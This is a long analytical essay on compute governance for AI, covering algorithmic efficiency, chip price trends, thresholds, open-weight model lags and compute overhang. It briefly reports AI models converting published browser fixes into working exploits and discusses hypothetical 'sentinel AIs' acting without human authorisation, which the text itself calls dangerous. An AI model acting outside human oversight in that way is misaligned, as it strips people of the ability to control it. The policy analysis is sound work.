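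A regulator who wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach should care most about catch-up progress, including the part that comes from copying. The high figures may be realistic if a company already sells access to a model with that ability, because latecomers can copy it. If a limit has stopped everyone from building such a model, there is nothing to copy, and a lower figure seems more appropriate.

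### Lowering the limit or raising it

An obvious remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines a plan under which governments would ban training runs above a certain size and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would have to lower the limit once developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than it allowed.

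It would be hard to lower the limit fast enough to keep up with better algorithms. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and r is 3, holding it back would mean lowering the limit to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, less than a fifth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. If r is 6, the limit would have to fall below the compute Meta used to train its largest LLaMA model. Errors in estimating r also compound. A regulator who assumes r is 2 when it is 6 will, after three years, have set the limit 27 times too high.

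Lowering the limit also means monitoring smaller clusters, which conflicts with Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone. It also works only for a while. Barnett accepts that if algorithms keep improving, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance once a single consumer graphics processor could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

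He argues that if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, they would probably also need some limits on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Inspectors might keep track of the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. He thinks it helps that few people can advance the state of the art, but he acknowledges that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the research themselves would make the limits much harder to enforce.

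Saying that control of compute lasts only if governments also control algorithms is a large concession, because proponents had chosen compute on the grounds that nobody could control algorithms. The concession applies to a lasting ban, but much less to a rule under which companies report their largest training runs.

There are reasons to raise the threshold instead for a reporting rule of that kind, which is meant to identify the developers of the most capable models. If training compute keeps growing 4.4-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, a threshold that catches only the largest runs today will catch many ordinary ones in three years unless the regulator raises it 85-fold. A related worry applies to know-your-customer checks, which would require cloud companies to identify their large customers. Sastry and colleagues mention that a threshold that is high now may eventually cover much of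 the industry.

A single limit on compute cannot both follow the frontier and hold back a fixed capability. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a limit that follows the frontier would reach about 8.5 × 10^27 after three years. If r is 3, a limit that holds back a fixed capability would by then be about 2,300 times lower than that.

Sastry and colleagues recommended reviewing thresholds at least once a year, and noted that a control can become too loose or too strict. They pointed to a possible template in the US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins, which require a review of the controlled list at least every two years. Regular reviews are sensible, but they don't determine whether to raise or lower the limit. That depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute capabilities or from its lead over other models.

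Pilz and colleagues described two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets the biggest spenders reach a higher level for the same money. Because both happen at once, companies with the most compute would usually encounter new dangers first, even as older capabilities spread. One exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where the leaders eventually can't improve further and everyone else catches up.

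If the leaders' better models can protect people against weaker ones, as may be possible in cybersecurity, the gap between them matters most, and it makes sense to raise the limit as the frontier advances. If an attack would be devastating however good the best models are, as Pilz and colleagues feared might be true of biotechnology, what matters is the absolute capability of the weaker models, and raising the limit would be a mistake. The proponents therefore had a good answer to the objection for rules aimed at frontier models, but they conceded it for rules aimed at a fixed dangerous capability. Sastry and colleagues wrote that progress in hardware and software would erode many of the mechanisms they proposed.

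### Would a limit speed up the research that defeats it?

People who cannot get more compute have a reason to use what they have more efficiently. Sastry and colleagues raised this objection to their own argument, writing that extra scrutiny of large training runs could encourage research into better algorithms. They replied that these incentives were "already very strong", because a more efficient algorithm is worth as much to a developer as extra chips.

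Heim had made much the same point in *AI Compute 101*, an interview with Jordan Schneider about chips and AI policy. Companies that spend millions on training want systems that use less compute, he said, because a 10 percent reduction saves them a lot of money. Schneider was less sure that the savings mattered so much to a rich company. He thought outsiders with less money but many more people might do more to improve efficiency, and gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that volunteers worked on after its release until it could run on an iPhone.

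In the same conversation, Heim gave a reason to take the worry seriously. He said that for decades programmers could write wasteful software because faster processors would soon make up for it, and that there might be more of a push for efficiency if hardware stopped improving so quickly. A legal limit could have a similar effect, even though the incentive to improve efficiency was already strong. A company that can buy more chips will compare their price with the cost of research, but once it reaches the limit, it can make progress only through research.

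Erdil and Besiroglu found weak evidence of this in their data. In the comparison between AlexNet and ResNet50, an image classifier from 2015, algorithms that saved compute contributed about 11 times as much as algorithms that made better use of data. The ratio was about seven in the comparison with a much larger recent model. They suggested that compute budgets might have grown fast enough to reduce the need for methods that save compute. However, the difference between the ratios is small and the estimates are uncertain.

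A limit could also slow algorithmic research down. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers use compute to try out new designs, and that some insights may appear only at large scale. Researchers who can't run large experiments may therefore be less able to find efficient methods, even if they are more eager to. Neither the proponents nor their critics had measured which effect is stronger by 2024. Chinese developers working under the October 2022 controls, such as DeepSeek, later became the most discussed test case. Judged only as an argument, the reply from Sastry and colleagues suggests that a limit is unlikely to start a race for efficiency, because one already existed, but it doesn't establish how much a limit would speed that race up.

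## Would cheaper and more widespread chips put compute out of reach of control?

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations in a training run, and chip makers reduce the price of each operation, so the two savings multiply. If the compute needed for a capability halves every year and a dollar buys a third more compute each year, the cost of that capability falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

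Falling prices led people to doubt that dangerous training runs would stay too expensive for most developers. They also wondered whether those developers would use specialised AI chips or ordinary processors, which are already widespread. Proponents wanted to monitor the specialised chips in data centres, which works only if nobody can train the same models on ordinary processors.

### How fast chips got cheaper

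Researchers measure price-performance as the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. Early estimates of its growth varied widely. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the price of a given level of performance took 5, 10 or 17 years to fall tenfold, depending on the type of arithmetic.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu produced a firmer figure for Epoch AI in 2022. They merged two datasets of graphics processors (GPUs), removed duplicates, and dropped chips from before 2006, whose performance figures they could not check. This left 470 models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across all of them (95 percent confidence interval: 2.24 to 2.72 years) and every 2.95 years for the best-value chip of each month. It doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 models common in AI research, but Hobbhahn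 and Besiroglu suspected this rate was faster because researchers had moved to better chips over time. They considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible.

The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* dissented, arguing that a study of GPUs alone captures only one technology, whose progress eventually slows. Over the longer history of computing, new technologies have replaced old ones, and a curve fitted to that history gives a current price-performance doubling time of 0.93 years, which keeps getting shorter. This assumes that a successor to the GPU will arrive in time to continue the trend.

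So far, progress has been faster than Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's estimate but much slower than that curve. Epoch AI calculates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, which means doubling every 1.7 years. The table applies each rate to a training run that costs $100 million today:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain | Cost of the same run after five years |
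|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit arithmetic | 5.1 years | 17 years | $51 million |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, best-value chips | 2.95 years | 9.8 years | $31 million |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, all chips | 2.46 years | 8.2 years | $24 million |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, chips common in AI research | 2.07 years | 6.9 years | $19 million |
| Epoch AI, purchases from 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | $14 million |
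| The forum post's curve, held at its current rate | 0.93 years | 3.1 years | $2.4 million |

The last column probably understates future costs, because it treats the whole cost as hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* notes that price-performance leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. These also make a large cluster hard to hide.

At any of the measured rates, hardware improvements alone would take more than five years to cut the cost of a $100 million training run to $10 million. The compute used in the largest runs grew much faster than hardware improved, so cheaper chips did not enable small developers to train frontier models. They did make older capabilities more affordable, as proponents of compute governance accepted.

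The number of chips needed for a given training run falls even faster than the run's cost, because each generation of chip is more expensive as well as more powerful. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but Epoch AI estimates that its performance is roughly 200 times as high. On paper, 25 GB300s therefore match 5,000 P100s. Heim suggested to Wiblin and Harris that there could be a register of everyone who had more than 5,000 chips. Such a register would have to base its threshold on performance, or regularly lower the number of chips.

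### The gain from shorter numbers

Some of the improvement in AI hardware came from less exact arithmetic. A computer stores each number as a string of binary digits, or bits. Using 16 bits instead of 32 makes each number less precise but lets the chip process more numbers per second. Neural networks can still be trained with a good deal of rounding, so developers moved to shorter numbers.

Hobbhahn and other colleagues returned to the subject in 2023 with Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covered 1,948 general GPUs and 47 chips that researchers had used for notable AI models. Pilz and colleagues drew on this study when they wrote that specialised features such as support for shorter numbers had improved price-performance up to another tenfold.

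This gain is a jump that does not seem to have changed the underlying trend. For the 91 chips with 16-bit figures in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data, 16-bit price-performance doubled about every 2.3 years, which was not significantly different from the 32-bit trend. Developers also can't keep halving precision for long, since going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings.

A chip may do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which complicates any limit that counts operations. Epoch AI's recent figures avoid this problem by multiplying the number of operations by their length in bits. The 49 percent annual growth therefore excludes the gain from using shorter numbers and isn't directly comparable with the 2022 estimate.

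### Speed without memory

A chip with a low price per operation is not necessarily good at training large models. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the usual trends describe only a chip's speed, but the chip also has to store the model and move numbers in and out of memory. The AI chips of 2023 had 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models took up roughly half a terabyte to a terabyte. Storing such a model would fill between 7 and 13 of the 80-gigabyte chips, and training needs extra memory for intermediate results.

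Someone with a single fast chip could keep most of the model on a hard disk and fetch each part when needed. But a disk is far slower than a chip's own memory, so the chip would be idle most of the time. Heim said the resulting slowdown was very large. He thought a person might one day own a chip theoretically fast enough to train a large model and still need many more for their memory.

Memory has improved more slowly than speed. On the data-centre GPUs Nvidia has released since the mid-2000s, the speed of 16-bit operations doubled every 1.44 years, but memory size and bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data to and from memory) took more than three years to double. Over ten years at those rates, speed grows about 120-fold and memory about eightfold. A chip can then do about 15 times as many operations for every number it fetches from memory, but much of its speed is wasted unless software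 can use the extra operations.

This is a good reply to the fear Heim was discussing, that people will soon train the largest models at home. It is a weaker reply to concerns about small companies, which can afford 13 chips, or several hundred if they need them for speed. Lower-precision numbers also help these companies, since storing a model in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the space it takes.

Wiblin doubted that such obstacles would cause much delay. He argued that when several things improve exponentially, a task that has to become four times easier is delayed by only another year or two. That is about right if Heim's two working assumptions hold: that the compute needed halves every year and that price-performance doubles every two years. If memory itself is the obstacle and nobody finds a way around it, a fourfold improvement at the historical rate takes more than six years. The obstacles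 Heim raised would slow the decline of control but not prevent it.

### Could ordinary processors do the work?

By mid-2022, the small literature on compute governance also included the worry that developers might be able to build advanced AI with general-purpose processors (CPUs), which are found in every computer. Plans to control compute assumed that advanced AI needed specialised chips, which could be up to a thousand times as efficient as CPUs at AI calculations. But developers might have been using those chips for convenience, and different software might get the same results from a CPU.

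The main evidence for this was *SLIDE* (Chen et al., 2019), which presented a new way of training neural networks. In an ordinary network, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. For any one input, many units therefore contribute nothing. A GPU calculates them all anyway, because it is built to perform the same operation on large blocks of numbers.

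SLIDE skips most of the units that are unlikely to matter. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, a search method that groups similar items together. The program first groups the units by their weights. For each input, it finds the matching groups, calculates only the units in them and adjusts only those units' weights. This requires fewer operations but many lookups in scattered parts of memory, which a CPU handles better than a GPU.

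On a CPU with 44 cores, the program trained a network up to 3.5 times as fast as standard software did on Nvidia's V100, which Chen and colleagues considered the best hardware available. It was also up to ten times as fast as standard software on a CPU. Accuracy was similar in both comparisons. After later work with researchers at Intel, the program was up to seven times as fast as standard software on the V100. ThirdAI, a start-up that grew out of the research, announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on CPUs.

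If CPUs worked for AI in general, controls on AI chips would miss much of the relevant hardware. CPUs have a much larger second-hand market than AI chips, and many existing supercomputers run on them. A regulator would also need to deal with Intel, which was a minor maker of AI chips but a leading maker of CPUs.

There were strong reasons to doubt that it would, and the original version of the worry included most of them. The experiments used extreme classification, in which a program chooses among as many labels as a shop has products, which can be hundreds of thousands. The network has one output unit for each label, and nearly all of these units are irrelevant to any one input. If only one unit in 200 matters, skipping the others removes 99.5 percent of the work in that layer. Other networks have far fewer units that a program can safely ignore.

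Chen and colleagues had not yet extended SLIDE to convolutional layers, a standard part of image-recognition systems. The best way to group the units depended on the data, and a later version that dealt with this was more complicated. The CPU machine in the experiments was no cheaper than the GPU it beat. It was also unclear whether the advantage would survive in models with a trillion parameters spread over many machines. Chen and colleagues hoped so, since machines that update only a few weights have little to send each other, but they had not built such a system. SLIDE was not adopted nearly as widely as the transformer, which developers were using almost everywhere within about three years.

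Heim thought that someone using ordinary chips would need around 100 times as many of them, which he considered very hard to arrange. Buyers' later spending suggests he was right about the advantage of specialised chips. In the last quarter of 2025 they spent about $60 billion on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data, which would make little sense if CPUs worked equally well. Developers did adopt mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of a network at a time, but they train these on AI chips. The worry about CPUs has therefore been answered fairly clearly, more by evidence from the market than by anything proponents wrote.

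Proponents were also unworried about more exotic replacements for conventional chips. In a joint 2024 paper, they described quantum computers as distant and poorly suited to training AI, and optical computing as mostly speculative. They considered chips modelled on the brain useful mainly for running models, and thought these would probably depend on the existing silicon supply chain for some time.

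### Telling an AI chip from a gaming chip

Gaming GPUs are a more serious problem than CPUs because they do the same kind of calculation as AI chips. Proponents wanted to leave consumer hardware unregulated, which requires a rule that separates gaming GPUs from AI chips.

By one estimate, AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, and less than 1 percent of high-end chips. This suggests that compute governance need not mean regulating every phone and washing machine. But these figures count chips, not computing power, and AI chips hold a larger share of computing power because each one is so fast.

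The figures are also several years old. Even if production of AI chips had grown a hundredfold since 2022 and production of other chips had not changed, only about one chip in 4,000 would be an AI chip. Their share of high-end chips could have changed much more, since a tenfold increase in production would bring it close to 10 percent.

A speed threshold meant to identify AI chips would cover more ordinary chips over time, because those get faster too. Heim warned Wiblin and Harris that a fixed limit on performance would affect gaming GPUs at once and a MacBook in about five years. For this reason, the October 2022 controls also used a chip's speed in exchanging data with other chips as a criterion.

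Heim's five years may have been too short. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that the raw speed of GPUs doubled every 2.31 years, which is about 4.5-fold growth in five years. At that rate, a laptop chip ten times too slow to reach the limit would get there in about 7.7 years, and one a hundred times too slow would take about 15. Consumer chips will eventually reach any fixed limit, but nobody can say when without knowing how far below it they start. A regulator can keep them below the limit by raising it, but that also frees AI chips that used to be above it from control.

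Heim thought controls should target supercomputers. He worried about a chip that was one of 10,000, not one that worked with 100 others. Some export rules already covered whole supercomputers, and he recalled that they defined a supercomputer by the computing power in a given area. An owner could avoid that definition by placing the machines further apart. A better rule would stop chips from joining large clusters while leaving them useful on their own, but in 2023 Heim said it was an open question how to design one.

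In their 2024 paper, proponents described one possible version, a chip that could communicate at full speed with a fixed group of approved neighbouring chips but only slowly with anything outside it. Gamers would not notice, because games gain nothing from thousands of linked GPUs. The right speed for outside communication was still unknown, and the restriction might interfere with scientific computing. Wiblin and Heim also agreed that people would try to break any mechanism built into a chip and that some would succeed.

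A warning in the same paper weakens the division between AI chips and everything else. Proponents wrote that no basic fact of engineering prevents someone from training a model on many gaming GPUs, either in one dedicated cluster or, if the technology improves, across many sites. Training this way would be less efficient, but perhaps not by enough to put off a determined developer. They conceded that governments might then have to rely more on other tools.

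Exempting consumer hardware protects ordinary people from intrusive rules, and the public would probably not accept any rules without the exemption. But as consumer hardware improves, the exemption covers more and more computing power. Proponents kept the exemption and accepted that some risky capabilities would end up on hardware they could not govern.

### More chips and more designers

The supply of AI chips has grown enormously since these debates. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures for spending and relative performance per dollar, in 2025 dollars, and converts purchases into H100 equivalents at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000.

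| Quarter | Spending on AI chips | Performance sold, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | $3.8 billion | 130,000 |
| Last quarter of 2023 | $15.5 billion | 530,000 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $38.5 billion | 1.9 million |
| Last quarter of 2025 | $60.1 billion | 5.4 million |

Quarterly spending rose 16-fold, and the performance sold rose about 40-fold. Lower prices therefore explain only a factor of about 2.5, and the rest came from buyers spending more. The chips sold over the three years had the combined performance of about 22 million H100s, or 1,100 clusters the size of the one Amazon announced in 2023.

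Not all of these chips are in use, and the sales figures do not show how many buyers there were. But the market was much smaller when Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations were ordering chips by the thousand. If a regulator kept the threshold at 1,000 H100s, the chips sold since then could fill 22,000 clusters of that size. The regulator would have to raise the threshold to keep its list short, and small clusters that once stood out would then go unnoticed.

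More companies now design AI chips, too. Epoch AI's price data covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, but leaves out those from companies including Intel, Groq, Cerebras, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. A regulator could no longer get a complete count from Nvidia alone. Even so, the market remained concentrated in late 2025, when Nvidia's chips accounted for at least 80 percent of the spending that Epoch AI tracked. Many of the newer designers also depend on the same few manufacturers as Nvidia, so a government could still count a large share of the chips at the factory.

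The cheapest computing power has not spread widely either. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but that figure is based on what Google pays to have the chip made. An outside customer who rents one also pays Google's margin. Until recently Google kept its chips for its own work and its cloud business, so it always knew where they were. Google and its partner Broadcom have now begun selling them directly to other companies.

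## How long could control of compute last, and what would follow it?

Better algorithms and cheaper chips both reduce the cost of training, so a limit on compute can only delay any particular capability. In the June 2023 interview from Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin asked Heim when an individual could train GPT-4 with about $100,000 worth of hardware. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had put the original cost at more than $100 million.

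### From $100 million to $100,000

The cost has to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. On Heim's two working assumptions, better algorithms contribute one halving a year and cheaper hardware contributes half of one:

log2(1,000) / (1 + 0.5) = 9.97 / 1.5 ≈ 6.6 years

Heim's spoken answer was "seven to eight years". A few minutes earlier he had said that the price-performance of hardware might take 2.5 years to double. At that slower rate, the answer would be 7.1 years.

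The result depends much more on algorithms than on hardware. The table keeps Heim's two-year doubling for hardware and varies the yearly fall in the compute needed, using the estimates discussed earlier:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until GPT-4 costs $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times (Hernandez and Brown) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 2 times (Heim's working figure) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
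| 2.52 times (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 times (low end of Barnett's range) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 60 times (high end of Barnett's range) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Wiblin said he was making things hard for himself by choosing $100,000. Many organisations can spend $1 million or $10 million, and anyone short of chips can run a smaller cluster for longer. On Heim's assumptions, a company with $10 million could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 by late 2025.

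The starting cost is uncertain too. Heim thought Altman's figure covered the whole development of GPT-4 and that the final training run might have cost less than half as much. Starting from $50 million shortens the wait to six years. But Wiblin was more worried about GPT-4's successors than about GPT-4 itself, and each tenfold increase in the starting cost adds 2.2 years. Heim treated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a tenfold increase in compute, but by the estimates given earlier it was about 65-fold. Another step of that size would add four years.

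Heim expected the real wait to be longer than he had calculated. Besides the doubts about algorithms and memory described above, one reason was that a small company might have enough chips but too little data. Wiblin thought this might matter most for models trained on video, which is much harder to store and move than text. But he also saw reasons for a shorter wait. Latecomers could train on GPT-4's answers, and many people outside the big companies were working hard on AI because they didn't want a few firms to control it.

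Wiblin concluded that an individual would certainly be able to train GPT-4 within 15 years, and perhaps within ten, if not within seven. He therefore thought control of compute would last for "a five- or 10-year era". After that, governments would have to restrict hardware far more heavily, gather it in places they could watch, or accept that nearly everyone had access to powerful models. Heim didn't really dispute this. He said that stopping access forever was a very high bar and that control of compute "buys us a couple of more years".

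### What the leaders gain from the same savings

The savings that help an individual catch up with GPT-4 also help OpenAI build something better. Heim made this point in the interview, and Pilz and colleagues made it the proponents' main reply in November 2023. They took the idea from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe on data efficiency, or how little data a system needs to reach a given performance. Heim advised listeners to read that paper and replace "data" with "compute".

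The model has two steps. A developer spends i dollars, which buy b operations, and those operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h stands for the price-performance of hardware and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

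Pilz and colleagues illustrate falling costs with an image classifier that is 93 percent accurate on ImageNet. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That fall of more than 200-fold in four years is close to what the separate trends predict. Together, a nine-month halving time for algorithms and a two-year doubling time for hardware would cut the cost about 160-fold.

Suppose a leading AI company, an ordinary company and an individual all develop AI on very different budgets. The leading company is the first to build a model with some dangerous capability X. A few years later the ordinary company can afford X, and eventually the individual can too. But by the time the ordinary company has X, the leading company may already have found Y, which is more dangerous. A government that watches the biggest spenders therefore sees each new danger before it spreads, even though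 it can't stop it from spreading later.

The model guarantees the leader a lead but does not determine how long it lasts. If the leader spends S, the follower spends s, and the cost of every capability halves h times a year, the follower arrives after

log2(S / s) / h years.

At Heim's rate of 1.5 halvings a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget is 4.4 years behind. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, the same follower is about one year behind. Faster progress therefore doesn't change the leader's advantage in effective compute, but it gives everyone else less time to prepare.

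Pilz and colleagues first assumed constant budgets, but dropped that assumption because the largest developers had been doubling their spending on training about every two years. If a leader does this while a follower's budget stays the same, the follower's lag grows by about four months every year. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret and design their own chips. Pilz and colleagues expected these advantages to widen the gap, at least in the near term.

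All of this assumes that more compute continues to produce useful improvements. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, as they did in recognising handwritten digits, they lose their lead. A device that only has to recognise a short list of spoken commands has a ceiling too, since understanding rarer words would not make it more useful. General-purpose models do not seem to have reached such a ceiling. In April 2026 two new models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing in 2023. The tests don't show how much of the improvement came from extra training compute, but the leaders were still finding new capabilities.

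### Using the head start

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up with the leading companies the "critical period". They want those companies to use it to test their models for dangerous abilities, warn governments about what they find, and protect the models from theft. Governments could then strengthen defences before less careful developers have models with the same abilities. Governments could also try to lengthen the period by limiting irresponsible developers' access to compute.

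Some of the defences would use the leaders' better models. In cybersecurity, a stronger model might find and help repair flaws before a weaker one could exploit them. Even if both models were equally good, a large company could run many more copies. Other defences need no AI. Companies that make DNA could screen their orders, so that someone who learned from a model how to make a pathogen would still struggle to get the materials.

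In the interview, Wiblin took the idea of AI defence to its conclusion, imagining "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and stop attacks by other AI systems faster than any person could follow. Such systems would need authority to act without asking anyone, which he described as an extremely dangerous use of AI. Heim replied that they were speculating and that people might keep more control than Wiblin feared. But Pilz and colleagues raised the same problem in their paper, writing that a defensive system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to make decisions in real time, and that protecting people from manipulation might mean reading their private messages.

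The reply also relies on the leaders being responsible. Heim called them the "nice guys", on the grounds that governments could regulate them. If the leaders' models are hard to control, nobody can safely use them for defence, and followers will eventually build models that are just as hard to control. Pilz and colleagues accepted this limitation and added that a company gives up some of its lead if it slows down to make its models safer.

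### How long the head start lasts in practice

The simple version of the model assumes that people can use only AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues knew this was untrue, since Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, is therefore a better guide to the critical period than the cost of training GPT-4 from scratch.

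Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, three months behind the best models overall. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For the first months of 2026, it put the average lag at four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which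 Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had few such networks, and they lacked the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, adds two more estimates from autumn 2026:

| Models or period | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
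| Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| October 2025 estimate | General index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 estimate | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 estimate | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

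These figures come from different tests, so they don't clearly show whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but all are far below five years. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

A lag in months can still make open models look closer than they are. yaroslavvb (2026) explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the usual method takes an open model's score and looks for the first closed model that reached it. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 matched it, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag didn't show how long open models would need to get there. The same applies to AISI's results. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, but it came out in June 2026,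 after the large jumps of April.

Later tests suggest that those jumps did extend the lead. In August 2026, The Decoder reported that AISI and its US counterpart had jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test measured how far each model got towards turning 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was a long way behind the leading American models, which averaged about 76 percent.

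Wiblin's figure of five to ten years was for how long it would take before small developers could train powerful models themselves. The lag of a few months is shorter because well-funded companies train large models and give them away. In principle, controls on compute can apply to those companies, since they need large clusters too. But a rule in one country does not bind developers in another, and no rule on training can recall weights that people have already downloaded. For people willing to use someone else's model, the period of control that Wiblin described had in effect shrunk to less than a year.

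### Does a lead protect anyone?

Cybersecurity defenders can make some use of a lag of a few months. AISI describes it as time to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Once defenders publish a fix, though, a stronger model helps them only if users receive the fix quickly. The fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so a model well behind the frontier can be good enough to exploit it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but not yet sent them to users.

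This result weakens the reply from Pilz and colleagues but doesn't refute it. Defenders can deliver updates faster, and a better model may help them do so. Against some dangers, though, defenders have far fewer options. Pilz and colleagues gave the example of a toxic agent designed with an AI model that predicts how proteins behave. A somewhat better model might still fail to find a cure.

A danger like this depends on the absolute capability of the weaker model. The critical period still gives governments some warning, which they can use to screen DNA orders or restrict laboratory equipment. But once these measures are as good as they can be, extending the leader's advantage adds nothing, and the important date is again when the dangerous capability becomes widely affordable.

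Heim offered some reassurance in the interview by comparing powerful models to guns. Many people can buy guns, he said, but most don't want to do terrible things with them. This argument is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of attackers. It offers little reassurance if one attacker can kill a very large number of people, because the access effect keeps adding potential attackers and only one of them has to try.

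Pilz and colleagues wrote that even strict oversight of compute might not fully control the spread of capabilities that strongly favour the attacker. They argued that governments should act early against such capabilities, possibly with moratoria on particular areas of research.

### Would a limit store up a sudden jump?

Another objection, common in the 2023 debates about pausing AI, was that delay could itself be dangerous. While a limit on training is in force, chips keep getting cheaper and companies may keep buying them. If the limit then ends suddenly, developers could use all this extra compute, known as a compute overhang, at once. Critics feared that AI would then improve too quickly for anyone to notice mistakes in one model and correct them before the next.

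AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists the points on which the argument depends. The first is whether a developer that stops scaling up its training runs and later starts again would catch up to where it would have been, or only resume its old rate of growth. AI Impacts thought the answer was somewhere in between.

Suppose a government caps the largest training runs at 10^26 FLOP for three years, and that without the cap they would have grown 4.4-fold a year. If developers catch up completely, the largest run jumps 85-fold as soon as the cap ends. If they only resume their old growth rate, it grows 4.4-fold in the first year. Cheaper hardware accounts for little of the 85-fold jump. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the same money buys only 2.8 times as much compute after three years, so the developer would also have to spend 30 times as much.

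A developer can't spend 30 times as much overnight, because large data centres take years to build. This makes a full and immediate catch-up unlikely if companies stop building during the limit. But they may well keep building, since a rule that covers only training leaves them free to add chips for serving customers, and they could switch those chips to training when the rule ended. The size of the jump would then depend on how many of these chips they had bought.

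Experience also matters. AI Impacts argued that a developer would do better on a run of 10^28 FLOP if it had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Better models also speed further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and investment, and helping with the research. A limit interrupts these effects, which is another reason to expect less than a full catch-up. Better algorithms should add relatively little to the jump, since developers can use most of them within the limit as soon as they find them. The exceptions are methods that work only at larger scale.

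Even a large overhang does no harm if nobody can use it, so people also disagreed about how the limit would end. A government might let it expire, repeal it after a rival country made a startling advance, or lose a court case over it. Developers might also evade it. AI Impacts considered a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and suggested a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits for large runs instead of a ceiling with an end date.

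Gloor (2023) questioned the objection on different grounds in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. He divided the growth of training compute into two phases. In the "ramp-up" phase, developers keep increasing their budgets. In the "ramped up" phase, the leading developer already spends as much as it is willing to, and compute grows mainly because hardware gets cheaper.

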